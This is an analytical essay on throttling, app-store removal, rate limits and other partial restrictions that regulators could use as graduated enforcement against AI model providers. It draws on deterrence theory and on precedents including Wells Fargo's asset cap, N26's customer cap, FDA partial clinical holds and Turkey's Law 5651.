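# Throttling and partial access restriction as graduated enforcement against AI services

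## How AI services reach users and where access can be restricted

A partial access restriction is an order that makes an online service slower, more limited or harder to obtain without closing it to everyone. The best-known form is throttling, which means deliberately slowing data to and from a chosen service. Governments have used such orders mostly against social networks and messaging apps, and more recently against AI chatbots. A regulator that oversees model providers (companies that develop AI models and offer access to them) can use these orders as a step between a fine and a ban. They are one tool of graduated enforcement, in which the regulator imposes increasingly severe sanctions and lifts them when the offender complies.

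AI services can be throttled or partially restricted because most users do not have their own copy of the model. It runs in a data centre, and several companies handle the traffic between it and the user. The businesses between provider and user, such as internet providers, app stores, cloud hosts and payment firms, are called intermediaries. A regulator can address an order to the provider or to an intermediary, and the effect depends heavily on which one receives it.

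### From a phone to a model and back

Apple and Google can restrict access to a chatbot app by removing it from their app stores. When Apple removed TikTok from its American store in January 2025, it announced an end to both downloads and updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed TikTok From the App Store* (2025). Installed copies stayed on people's phones, but users could not download the app again after deleting it or restore it on a new device, according to an Apple support page quoted by the news site MacTrast. Removal therefore has little effect on existing users until their phone breaks or the app needs an update. TikTok also stopped working for Americans that weekend, but that was because TikTok itself made the app unavailable. Removal from an app store also does not block the service's website, and many chatbots work in a browser.

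The question then leaves the phone over an internet provider's network. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI models and divided an exchange into four stages: a handshake that sets up the connection, the upload of the prompt, a processing stage in which almost no data moves, and the response. Encryption hides the question from the internet provider, but often not the name of the service, which is sent in readable form during the handshake, as Hall, Aaron and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*. The provider can therefore identify a particular chatbot's traffic but not the dangerous requests within it.

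Once it has identified the traffic, the internet provider can give the phone a false address for the service, refuse to forward the data, or forward it slowly. The first two methods make the app fail, with or without an explanation. If the data is slowed, users may simply believe that they have a poor connection, as Master and Spafford point out in *A Survey and Taxonomy of Internet Censorship Methods*. Restricting one service can also disrupt others, because many services share an address. Hall and colleagues mention that China once dropped all traffic to the code-hosting site GitHub for three days over a single repository. Some users will get around the restriction with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another place and can hide their location.

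The effect of throttling depends partly on how much data a service moves, and text requires very little. Ericsson, in *GenAI's impact on network data traffic today* (2025), used a week of traffic on one operator's network to estimate that the average user of Google's Gemini app moved about 2 megabytes a month. The figure for Invideo AI, a video generator, was 504 megabytes. At 1 megabit per second, transferring these amounts would take about 16 seconds and a little over an hour, respectively. The data date from April 2025, and Gemini comes preinstalled on Android phones, so light users probably lower its average. Even so, users of a video tool would notice throttling long before users of a text chatbot did. To disrupt the chatbot, an internet provider would have to cut the speed much further, or add delays and deliberately drop some of the data. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement*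 (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods.

The request finally reaches the provider's servers, sometimes through a content delivery network, a firm that receives traffic at a data centre near the user and passes it on. The provider's software checks the account, selects a model and applies the account's limits. The provider can restrict access more precisely than anyone else on the route because it knows which account sent the request, roughly where the connection comes from, and which model and feature the request needs. It can therefore block one group from using one model without affecting anyone else, and it can tell the blocked users why. Providers already use this control for their own reasons. Anthropic, for example, tightened its rules in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) after companies from regions it does not serve had kept gaining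 access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

The model often runs on other companies' machines. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, as it stood in July 2026, names six suppliers of cloud infrastructure for the company's business products: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. An order to one of them might reduce OpenAI's capacity, and users would notice slower replies or tighter usage caps, if anything. An order to all six could come close to a shutdown, and it would affect customers in every country those machines serve. A cloud host is also poorly placed to restrict some users and not others, since it generally cannot see which person a given machine is serving.

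The answer travels back over the same networks, either in chunks as the model produces it or in one piece, and the internet provider has a second chance to slow it.

These restrictions do not affect someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Once downloaded, the model can run without sending requests to another machine. A regulator can still act against websites that distribute the file and companies that sell access to the model from their own servers, but it cannot slow the copies that people already have.

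### A company's request through an API

Much AI use happens outside the provider's own app. An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send requests to a model. For example, an insurer's website might send each customer's description of an accident to a model for a summary. The customer's phone connects to the insurer's server, which connects to the model provider using a key that identifies the insurer's account.

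Most of the controls on the phone's route don't apply here. No app store is involved. The customer's internet provider sees a connection to an insurance company, and slowing the model provider's traffic on home and mobile networks doesn't affect a server in a data centre abroad. Only the model provider and the cloud host can still restrict access.

A provider can restrict access with rate limits, which cap how many requests or how much text a customer may send in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three caps for each class of model: requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes). The caps apply to a whole organisation and rise with its usage tier, and a customer who exceeds one receives an error and a waiting time, as Anthropic explains in *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. Companies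 already use rate limits for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator could order lower ones without anyone having to build anything new.

An order capping request rates would affect users unevenly. In one coding job that Nguyen and colleagues recorded, a single human instruction led the software to send 24 prompts over 15 minutes. A cap of one request a minute would lengthen that job to at least 23 minutes, but would not slow a person who types a question every few minutes.

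Different companies may also manage different routes to the same model. Customers can get Anthropic's Claude directly or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *API overview* explains that Anthropic operates some of those cloud routes and its partners operate others. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, manages the rate limits on its Bedrock service, whereas Anthropic manages them on the separate Claude Platform on AWS. An order requiring Anthropic to lower its own limits would therefore not change the Bedrock limits, unless the regulator also addressed Amazon or made Anthropic withdraw the model.

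People at the end of the chain may not know whose model they depend on. When access is restricted, the insurer's engineers see an error code while the customer's claims form hangs. Even large software companies pass requests along to other providers. Berry (2026) reports in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile* that since June 2026, OpenAI's own infrastructure can handle some requests to Microsoft 365 Copilot. A restriction on OpenAI could therefore affect an office worker's Microsoft software.

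### Telling the restrictions apart

Throttling slows a service without cutting it off, so a chatbot reply that used to take three seconds might take forty. A block is an order that makes a service unreachable in a territory through ordinary connections, though a user with a VPN may still get a reply. Severe throttling can have almost the same effect as a block, since a chatbot that needs ten minutes for each reply is practically unusable. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, describes throttling as a slowing intended to make internet access effectively unusable.

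Removing an app from an app store stops downloads and updates, but installed copies keep working, as happened with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in South Korea (DW, *DeepSeek*, 2025). A new-user freeze bars a service from taking new customers but lets it keep serving existing ones. An existing customer who buys a new phone can still install the app and sign in during a freeze, but she cannot get the app after a removal. New users can still open accounts on the website after a removal.

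Unlike throttling, a rate limit lets every answer arrive at full speed until the account reaches its cap, then blocks further answers until the period ends. A feature restriction switches off one function, such as editing photographs of real people, without affecting how fast or how often anyone can use the rest. A provider can also close a whole model to all users or only to some.

In research on internet censorship, Wendzel and colleagues distinguish measures that prevent access from those that limit it. Zhang and Sastry (2025), in *Censorship Chokepoints*, classify measures largely by visibility. They count app stores and AI models among the "hard" chokepoints, where people easily notice a restriction, and slowed connections among the "soft" ones. Both schemes are useful for detecting a restriction, but they leave out its purpose, which a regulator enforcing a safety duty has to consider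 first.

### Coercive and protective restrictions

A regulator imposes a coercive restriction to pressure the provider into complying, and a protective restriction to reduce the danger while the breach lasts. The test is whether the restriction would do any good if the provider never complied. A protective restriction would still do some good every day it was in force, while a coercive one would only make the service worse for users.

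Coercive and protective restrictions need different targets. Coercion works through lost revenue and annoyed customers, so a coercive restriction has to target something the provider values, whether or not it is dangerous. A protective restriction has to target whatever is dangerous, and any inconvenience beyond that is unnecessary.

British law comes fairly close to this distinction between punishment and protection without using those words. Under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers or app stores impede access to all or part of a service. The process starts from a provider's failure, as a punishment would, but the court must also find the order appropriate for preventing significant harm to people in the United Kingdom and proportionate to the risk of that harm. Because this test is protective, an order whose only merit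 was the pressure it put on the provider would have trouble passing it.

Three invented cases show how the distinction works in practice.

In the first case, a regulator has a chatbot slowed for everyone because its maker withheld documents about safety testing. The order is purely coercive, since slowing the chatbot doesn't change its answers. If it would help someone make a poison at full speed, it will still do so after a forty-second delay. The delay may reduce use, but it does little to prevent harm because casual users give up while people with a serious purpose wait. This is a degraded-service remedy, a partial restriction that a regulator imposes on a provider for breaking a duty and lifts when the provider cures the breach. Here the regulator can easily tell when the breach is cured, because the provider has to hand over the documents.

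In the second, an image tool loses one feature, which users had used to make fake nude pictures of real people. This stops the harm at the provider's servers and leaves the rest of the tool running, so the restriction is protective even if the company never apologises or changes its conduct. If the regulator had instead switched off a popular and harmless video feature to punish the company for the same pictures, the same type of measure would have been coercive, because that feature had no link to the danger. Where nearly the whole product is dangerous, a protective order can reasonably cover all of it. For example, a draft bill that the Australian Government published in September 2026 would let a regulator send removal notices to app stores and search engines over apps designed or predominantly used for generating such material.

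The third case is harder to classify because the restriction both protects people and puts pressure on the provider. A provider has released a model that is good at finding security holes in software, without the safeguards it had promised, and a regulator blocks access for anyone who has not proved their identity. If anonymous users are the main source of attacks, this protects people, though only as well as the identity check works, and a determined attacker can borrow an account. The provider also loses customers every day until the safeguards are in place, which the regulator may well have intended. The regulator's conditions for lifting the restriction show which purpose is the main one. The restriction is mainly coercive if the regulator would accept a promise and a payment, and mainly protective if it would wait for working safeguards.

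### Sanction, precaution, export control and censorship

In all three cases the provider broke a rule, so the restriction is a sanction. Governments also restrict services when nobody has broken a rule. They do so as a precaution when a service might be dangerous but there is not yet enough evidence to know. They also use export controls, usually for security reasons, to keep a technology from particular countries or people abroad, regardless of the provider's conduct.

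The meaning of "censorship" is contested. Hall and colleagues describe it as the suppression, by someone in power, of communication they consider objectionable, harmful, sensitive or inconvenient. That would cover an order against a chatbot for its political answers, but probably not an order over missing test reports. Master and Spafford quote a much wider definition by the researchers Aceto and Pescapé, "the intentional impairing or blocking of access to online resources and services", regardless of goal or legitimacy. By that definition, every network-level measure in this section is censorship, including one that a court approved to stop fake nudes. The wider definition suits engineers who measure interference with networks, but it cannot be used to determine whether a given order is justified.

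The same order can be described as a sanction, a precaution, an export control and censorship. If a government closes a provider's most capable model to users abroad after the provider failed to report a worrying test result, that failure makes the order a sanction. The order is also a precaution, because nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous. Like an export control, it excludes people by location, and a foreign journalist who relied on the model for research may fairly call it censorship. All four descriptions can apply because each concerns something different: what the provider did, how strong the evidence of danger is, whom the order excludes, and how it affects communication.

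Whether an order is described as a sanction, a precaution or an export control matters most for how it ends. A provider under a sanction can cure the breach, and a provider under a precaution can supply evidence that the model is safe. A provider under an export control may do both and remain restricted, because the order ends when the government changes its policy. This is a weakness when the restriction is used as pressure, because the provider has little reason to comply if complying does not get the restriction lifted.

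## The argument for a step between a fine and a ban

The argument for adding a step between a fine and a ban relies on the provider's expecting a restriction to end on compliance, and on several other assumptions. It has five premises:

1. Fines alone sometimes fail to change a company's conduct.
2. A regulator cannot credibly threaten to ban a service that much of the public uses.
3. A partial restriction can cost the provider more than compliance would.
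4. The regulator can lift the restriction quickly, which rewards compliance.
5. The regulator can tell when the provider has cured the breach.

If all five premises hold, a regulator that can order partial restrictions will get compliance in some cases where fines and bans would fail. The argument is about coercive restrictions, and a protective restriction may be worth having even if several of the premises are false.

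### Where fines fall short

The economic theory of deterrence assumes that people break rules when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere (Becker, 1974, *Crime and Punishment*). The deterrent effect of a penalty therefore depends on both its size and its likelihood. In an example from *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction amounts to an expected punishment of $100. A company that saves $500 by breaking the rule would expect to come out ahead.

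Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, shows how little a fine can matter to a big company. In 2016, US authorities fined it $185 million, less than 1% of its profit that year, over accounts staff had opened without customers' permission. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, restricted Wells Fargo's growth in 2018, it cited earlier orders from another regulator and a poor record of fixing problems, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

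A defender of fines can answer that these fines were too small. The regulator should raise them, or charge them daily until the company complies, which gives the company the same reason to hurry as a freeze would. Fines also waste less. The public receives the money the company pays, but when a freeze shuts out would-be users, nobody gains what they lose. Regulators may be inclined to overlook that loss because it doesn't appear in their budgets. Stigler argued that enforcement agencies do not fully account for the burdens they impose on the people and activities they regulate.

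If the company is solvent and has assets in the country, this objection may well be right. Daily fines work less well against other companies. Legislatures cap them, appeals can delay them for years, and a foreign company with no local assets may refuse to pay. When detection is unlikely enough, the fine needed to deter a company exceeds everything it owns, a problem the law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap in 1981. A fine also leaves a dangerous service in place while the company decides whether to pay, but an order to app stores or internet providers takes effect without the company's money or cooperation.

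### Why a ban is hard to threaten

Milder penalties are useful even when a regulator can threaten a ban, which would cost most providers far more than a fine. Stigler gives a reason to save severe penalties for severe offences. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Such a punishment provides no marginal deterrence, the additional penalty for a larger offence that gives an offender a reason to stop at the smaller one. Similarly, a provider that faces a ban for filing a safety report late has nothing more to lose by concealing a dangerous test result.

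Bans also hurt the public. When many people use a chatbot for work or study, a government that bans it takes the blame for the disruption, and a provider that knows this will take the threat less seriously. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an agency whose only strong sanction is drastic will seldom find it politically possible to use it, and that companies will notice.

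Their solution was the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, which should settle most cases. If the company refuses to cooperate, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. A new-user freeze would sit near the top, at roughly the level of a suspended licence. Turkey's rules for social networks escalate in a similar way, from fines to an advertising ban to slowed traffic.

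Stigler gave a separate, economic reason to start with light penalties. A first offence may be almost an accident, and the longer the authorities observe an offender, the better they can estimate how likely it is to offend again. A regulator that froze every provider at the first missed deadline would spend much of its effort on companies that would have complied after a phone call.

The pyramid also creates a difficulty for the argument. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, the lower steps work partly because the company can see worse ones above. If nobody believes the regulator will impose a ban, a provider can stay under a freeze indefinitely. The best reply is that a ban becomes more credible as a dispute goes on. Banning a popular chatbot over one late report would look absurd, but a ban would be easier to defend after its maker had defied a freeze for six months, because the regulator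 could show that it had tried something milder. This is a guess about politics, though, and a ban could instead become less credible, because a new-user freeze doesn't affect existing users and the public may lose interest.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black later raised other problems in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They pointed out that when the risk is catastrophic, a regulator may need to start near the top instead of climbing one step at a time. For example, a regulator with good evidence that an AI model helps people make biological weapons should not begin with a warning letter. Baldwin and Black also observed that competitors and industry culture often influence a company more than its regulator does. A provider racing its rivals to release a model may accept a sanction to gain a three-month lead.

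Drawing on the work of Australia's competition regulator, Christine Parker argued in *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) that tough enforcement can provoke a political backlash that weakens the regulator when businesses do not accept that an offence is morally serious. Duties to file safety documents seem especially likely to provoke such a backlash, since a company can present the breach as a paperwork dispute.

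### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, complying with a safety duty would cost a provider €4 million. If the provider refuses, the regulator might ban its service or freeze new sign-ups.

| Sanction | Cost to the provider | Chance of being imposed | Expected cost | Chance needed for an expected cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 100 | 2% | 2 | 4% |
| New-user freeze | 10 | 50% | 5 | 40% |

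A provider that compares average costs will ignore the threat of the ban, because 2 is less than 4, but comply under the threat of the freeze, because 5 is more than 4. The milder sanction deters better because the regulator is 25 times as likely to use it. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment affects offending more than its severity does, although he added that no prominent theory explained why. If this is also true of companies, the freeze has a larger advantage than the table shows.

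The two sanctions can also reinforce each other. Suppose the regulator bans one in ten of the providers that defy a freeze. That adds 10 to the expected cost of each freeze and raises the expected cost of refusing from 5 to 10. This example illustrates the enforcement pyramid, which depends on the regulator being willing to impose the ban.

The result is fragile. If the chance of a freeze falls from 50% to 35%, its expected cost is 3.5 and the provider refuses. The provider also refuses if evasion, for example through VPNs, reduces the damage from 10 to 7, or if compliance costs 6 instead of 4. A 5% chance of a ban, meanwhile, would deter as well as the freeze does.

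Owners' attitudes to risk can also change the answer. In the table, a small chance of ruin counts as no worse than its average cost, but owners may consider it worse. Suppose the company is worth 110, so that a ban would leave 10, and its owners value money by its logarithm, a standard assumption under which every halving of their wealth hurts equally. A 2% chance of losing 100 is then as bad for them as a certain loss of about 5.1. The ban now deters, and the freeze, which also comes to about 5.1, has no real advantage.

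The most awkward assumption is about how long the freeze lasts. Suppose it costs the provider 10 only if it lasts a full year, and the regulator lifts it as soon as the provider complies. The provider can then wait to see whether a freeze comes. Half the time none does, and the provider pays nothing. The other half, it complies three months into the freeze, having lost 2.5 to the freeze and spent 4 on compliance. Waiting therefore costs half of 6.5 on average, or 3.25, which is less than the 4 it would pay to comply at once. Waiting is cheaper whenever the provider can comply within about five months of the freeze starting.

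Lifting a restriction quickly therefore rewards a company already under it but weakens the threat to a company that is not. The regulator can fix this by adding a fine for the period of the breach, and the fine and restriction work better together here than either would alone. In the example, any fine above 1.5, charged together with the freeze, makes waiting more expensive than complying.

This argument assumes that a restriction can cost a provider more than compliance, which is often untrue. If a country supplies 2% of a provider's revenue, even a complete ban there puts only that 2% at stake, while a duty to change the model itself may impose costs worldwide. A freeze on new sign-ups may also hurt less than expected when a provider is short of computing capacity. OpenAI voluntarily paused new sign-ups for its paid ChatGPT plan in November 2023, when demand exceeded its capacity. The assumption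 is most likely to hold for large markets and for duties that are cheap to perform, such as handing over test results.

### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Financial regulators have taken a similar approach to companies that could afford to resist. On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, put the limit at $1.95 trillion in assets and reported the bank's estimate that the cap would cut that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million. The estimated loss for that year alone exceeded the entire 2016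 fine, and the cap could keep costing the bank money every year.

Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident it would meet the terms and would submit its plans within 60 days. The cap lasted seven years and four months. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it on 3 June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's changes, but left the rest of the order in force. It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 and said the repair work had "spanned nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve (2026)).

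Wells Fargo eventually met the conditions, so the cap counts as a slow success. It is hard to say how much credit the cap deserves, because the same order demanded specific reforms and the bank replaced four directors. The cap also did not prevent violations in other areas. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed other penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interests.

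A regulator would struggle to apply a similar cap to a model provider. Banks report their total assets under settled accounting rules, and supervisors examine them continuously. No comparable figure exists for an AI company. A regulator could cap its computing power or its user accounts, but neither is a close measure of danger. Wells Fargo also could not leave the United States, whereas a foreign AI provider can leave a small market.

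### N26's cap on new customers

The German case is closer to a new-user freeze. N26 is an app-based bank in Berlin. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, fined it €4.25 million in June 2021 for reporting suspicious transactions late. That October, BaFin limited N26 to 50,000 new customers a month, capped its mortgage exposure at €500 million and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the bank's fixes (BaFin, *N26 Bank GmbH*, 2021). The order became final on 6 November and allowed BaFin to loosen the limits gradually as the bank improved.

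BaFin raised the cap to 60,000 in December 2023, according to the business news site Born2Invest, and removed it on 1 June 2024, almost two years and seven months after the cap became final. N26 said it had invested more than €100 million over two years in its compliance, infrastructure and teams. That is over 20 times the 2021 fine, which suggests the fine alone would not have made the investment worthwhile. This does not prove that the cap led to the investment, since the bank also faced orders to fix specific faults and wanted better systems for its own growth. The fine and the cap also came only a few months apart, so nobody can know what the fine would have achieved with more time.

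A special audit in 2024, the year BaFin lifted the cap, still found serious deficiencies in risk management, complaint handling and the organisation of lending. BaFin appointed another monitor, demanded extra capital and stopped N26 from making new mortgage loans in the Netherlands. Banking Dive reported that this was the second time since 2021 that BaFin had ordered special oversight of the bank. This time BaFin restricted only one product in one country, and N26 could still take new customers.

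N26's cap had a protective purpose that a freeze on a chatbot might lack. BaFin blamed the bank's faults on its rapid growth, so slowing that growth gave the bank time to fix them. Freezing sign-ups at an AI company that has hidden a test result does nothing about the result. Customers would also be harder to count, because a bank has to identify each person who opens an account, while many chatbots ask for little more than an email address. A single API customer may also serve millions of people whom the model provider never sees.

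### The partial clinical hold

American drug regulation has the most developed procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one in progress. A partial hold allows some trials or parts of a trial to continue. Under *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), an FDA staff manual, staff first try to resolve the problem with the company unless patients face immediate and serious risk. Within 30 days of imposing a hold, they must send the company a letter explaining the reasons and what the company has to do. Once the company has addressed every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift, change or keep the hold.

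One recent example is the partial hold on a trial of the cancer drug lorigerlimab, which the American biotechnology company MacroGenics (2026) announced on 23 February. Four patients had suffered severe side effects, and one had died. The trial could not enrol new patients, but those already in it could keep receiving the drug. On 8 April, 44 days later, MacroGenics (2026) announced that the FDA had lifted the hold and that new patients would join under a revised plan with further precautions against blood and heart damage.

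Other partial holds apply only to certain ages. AJMC (2023), a medical journal's news service, describes one on a trial of the gene therapy lovo-cel. After a child developed persistent anaemia, the FDA barred the trial from enrolling or treating anyone under 18 from December 2021 to December 2022, while adults could still join. A regulator could likewise close an AI model to minors and keep it open to adults.

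These holds are little evidence of how a defiant company would respond, however. MacroGenics had voluntarily stopped enrolling patients before the FDA acted. Holds are often precautions, and the FDA can impose one without finding that a company broke a rule. The company also wants to satisfy the FDA anyway because it cannot sell the drug without approval. In most countries, an AI company can release a model without anyone's permission, so the regulator has to justify stepping in. Doctors were also watching the 41 people who had received the drug in MacroGenics's trial, whereas a chatbot's provider cannot follow what happens to millions of users after they close the app.

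### Lifting the restriction

The precedents give mixed support to the premise that regulators can lift a restriction quickly. One restriction lasted more than seven years, another more than two and a half, and a third about six weeks. Ending each one took a single decision, but the repairs had to be made and checked first, and more pressure can shorten that work only up to a point. A provider could hand over a missing test report in a day, but rebuilding its safety department would take longer.

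Regulators can also be slow to lift a restriction because they are more likely to be blamed for acting too early than for waiting another six months. A government may also keep a restriction in place for political ends. The FDA's 30-day limit partly helps, since a company knows when it will hear back. Lifting a restriction gradually helps too, because a company that receives part of the reward early has a reason to keep complying. BaFin let N26 take on another 10,000 customers a month before removing its cap, and the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo grow again nine months before it closed the case.

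The last premise, that the regulator can recognise a cure, is in my​ view the weakest for AI, so it deserves the hardest test.

 

N26 is a counterexample. BaFin had a special commissioner reporting on the bank's progress, yet it lifted the cap in the same year that an audit found serious deficiencies. Some of these were in areas the 2021 order had not covered, such as complaint handling, so BaFin may have been right that the original faults were mostly gone. The provider of an AI model could likewise fix the fault a regulator named and leave others in place.

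Checking a model is harder than checking a bank's procedures. A provider can train its model to pass a known set of tests, and users may find a way around a new safeguard a week after the regulator has approved it. Regulators can avoid part of this problem by tying the restriction to duties that an outsider can verify, such as publishing a report, admitting independent testers or switching off a feature. But meeting those duties may be weak evidence that the model is safe, since a provider can hand over every document on time and still have an unsafe model. A regulator that insists on proof of safety, however, may never be able to lift the restriction.

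## Slowing a service's traffic

Turkey and Russia have both tried to use throttling roughly as the argument for a middle step recommends, as pressure that ends once the company complies. Turkey wrote a detailed procedure into law in 2020 but has never reached the throttling stage. Russia slowed Twitter in 2021 with much less procedure, and from 2025 it restricted WhatsApp and Telegram in steps that ended close to a block. The technical lessons apply only partly to AI chatbots, which move different amounts of data than social networks and messaging apps.

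### How a network slows one service

An internet provider's equipment normally forwards each packet, a small parcel of data, using only its destination address. To slow one service, the provider or the government installs a device that examines more than the address, a technique called deep packet inspection. When a phone opens a connection, the device reads the service's name in the handshake and compares it with a list. If the name matches, the device limits that connection's speed. It must keep a record of the connection while the limit applies, because later packets don't repeat the name.

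The device can enforce the limit by delaying data or by dropping it. In traffic shaping, it holds excess packets in a queue and releases them at the permitted speed. In traffic policing, it drops the excess packets. The sender's computer detects the loss, sends the missing packets again and slows down, so a photograph still arrives whole, but in bursts with pauses.

A network can slow one part of a service separately only if that part has its own address, as when pictures are kept on their own server.

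### Turkey's Law 5651

Since October 2020, Turkey's internet law, Law No. 5651, has required foreign social networks with more than a million daily visits from Turkey to appoint a local representative to receive official notices and requests. The law also prescribes what happens to a company that refuses, and the Turkish text in Alomaliye's *İnternet Ortamında Yapılan Yayınların Düzenlenmesi ve* (2007) gives the steps and waiting periods. *Social Network Providers, Representatives and the Legal Framework*, by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), gives the date each platform complied.

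| Step | Earliest time | When Turkey took it | Platforms that gave notice of a representative before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from the regulator, BTK | At once | Autumn 2020 | VKontakte (early November 2020) |
| Fine of 10 million lira | 30 days after the warning | 4 November 2020 | None of those fined |
| Further fine of 30 million lira | 30 days after the first fine | 11 December 2020 | YouTube (16 December), TikTok (8 January 2021), Dailymotion (9 January), LinkedIn (16 January), Facebook and Instagram (18 January) |
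| Ban on new advertising | 30 days after the second fine | 19 January 2021 | Twitter (19 March), Pinterest (9 April) |
| Traffic cut by 50% | 3 months after the advertising ban | Never | |
| Traffic cut by up to 90% | 30 days after the first cut | Never | |

A company that resisted at every step would reach the first traffic cut after about six months and the second after about seven. BTK can impose the fines and the advertising ban itself, but it has to ask a criminal judgeship of peace, a single-judge court, for each traffic cut. On the second application, the judge may set the cut below 90%, but not below 50%. The law expressly allows BTK's president to object to the judge's decision, but the same passage includes no such right for the platform. Once BTK passes on an order, internet providers have four hours to carry it out.

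The condition for lifting the restrictions is unusually clear. When the platform appoints a representative, BTK collects only a quarter of the fines, the advertising ban ends, and the judge's orders lapse automatically. No official has to decide that the company has done enough, which removes one cause of the long delays in the Wells Fargo and N26 cases. The automatic lapse is possible only because the duty is simple enough for anyone to check.

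The size of the traffic cut is much less clear, because the law sets a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of. If a 90% cut applies to each user's connection, a household with a line of 50 megabits a second keeps 5, which is enough to watch video. If it applies to the platform's total traffic in Turkey, all users share a tenth of the capacity they normally fill at a busy hour, and the app would barely work. Turkish commentators generally expect a 90% cut to make a platform unusable, which makes sense only on the second reading.

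The law contains two other routes to throttling, both added in 2022. If a platform's representative withholds information that identifies suspects in certain criminal cases, a prosecutor can ask an Ankara court for a 90% cut straight away. The other route applies to platforms that ignore orders to remove content. İFÖD's *Crisis Plans, Sanctions and Interim Assessment* describes its steps as an advertising ban of up to six months, then a 50% cut, then up to 90%. Under this route, compliance ends only the throttling, so the advertising ban can run its full term even after a platform complies. This partly addresses the problem of companies waiting to see whether a sanction comes.

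### What made the platforms comply

İFÖD reports that Turkey has never throttled a platform under this procedure. İFÖD's *Bandwidth Throttling Practices* reports that the authorities also used none of the law's throttling sanctions in 2025. Turkey has repeatedly slowed social networks during protests and disasters, but under a separate emergency power unrelated to a company's compliance.

Nearly every large platform nonetheless appointed a representative within six months. Judging by the dates, the advertising ban was probably a stronger reason than the threat of throttling.

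BTK first fined nine services 10 million lira each on 4 November 2020, and none of them gave notice in the following five weeks. The fine was then worth roughly $1.2 million, a trivial sum for Facebook or YouTube. The discount for late compliance weakened the fines further. A platform that complied after both fines owed a quarter of the 40 million lira total, or 10 million, the same as the full amount of the first fine alone.

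YouTube complied five days after the second fine, possibly in response to it. The other four companies waited until 8 January or later, and Facebook's owner gave notice on 18 January, the day before the advertising ban took effect for companies that had not complied. Companies that cared mainly about the fines had no reason to wait until the fortnight before the ban. İFÖD also links the large platforms' compliance to the prospect of the ban.

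Twitter and Pinterest are the best evidence that the threat of throttling worked, since both complied only after the advertising ban had begun. Twitter announced its compliance about four weeks before BTK could have asked a judge for the first traffic cut, and Pinterest did so ten days before. But the ban also did more damage over time, because it prohibited new advertisements and contracts, so a platform's Turkish income would have shrunk as existing campaigns ended. The platforms may have been responding to the threat of throttling, the lost income or both. Bianet's *Turkey to require social media platforms to set up local companies* credits the advertising bans, the fines and the threat of throttling together, which is a fair summary of what outsiders can know.

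An unused sanction is hard to evaluate because the record looks the same whether companies comply out of fear of it or for other reasons. Telling these motives apart would require a comparison with platforms that faced the fines and the ban but no threat of throttling, and there are none in Turkey.

Companies also complied to varying degrees. In 2023 BTK set conditions for representative companies, covering ownership, capital, liability and names. İFÖD found that LinkedIn's company met none of them and that Google's and Meta's met them only in part. In 2025 LinkedIn switched to an individual representative. The threat of throttling apparently led companies to appoint representatives, but several did less than the rules required, and no throttling followed.

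### The 2024 threat against X and the 2026 changes

Turkey renewed the threat in April 2024. Şimşek (2024) reported in the Daily Sabah article *X faces bandwidth restrictions in Türkiye over law non-compliance* that BTK was preparing to cut the traffic of X, formerly Twitter, by 90%. According to the article, X had not appointed a representative or paid its fines, and had disobeyed court decisions.

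That account conflicts with the record from 2021, when Twitter announced its compliance, set up a Turkish company and got its advertising ban lifted. The dispute probably concerned newer rules on what kind of representative qualifies. The 2022 amendments gave platforms that already had a representative until about mid-April 2023 to meet the stricter requirements, and allowed BTK to skip the warning and fines for those that missed the deadline. BTK's detailed rules required the company's name to include both the platform's brand and the city where the company was established. TikTok's and Meta's Turkish companies added "İstanbul" to their names in mid-April 2023, and Google's followed in May. X's company became "X İstanbul" only after 25 April 2024, about a year late and shortly after the threat. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but X may have been planning the change anyway, since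 it had to replace the name Twitter eventually.

The threatened figure doesn't fit the law very well either. If a company's representative is missing or inadequate, the first cut is 50%, and a judge can order a cut of up to 90% only after another 30 days. As far as the public record shows, the 50% cut was never imposed on X.

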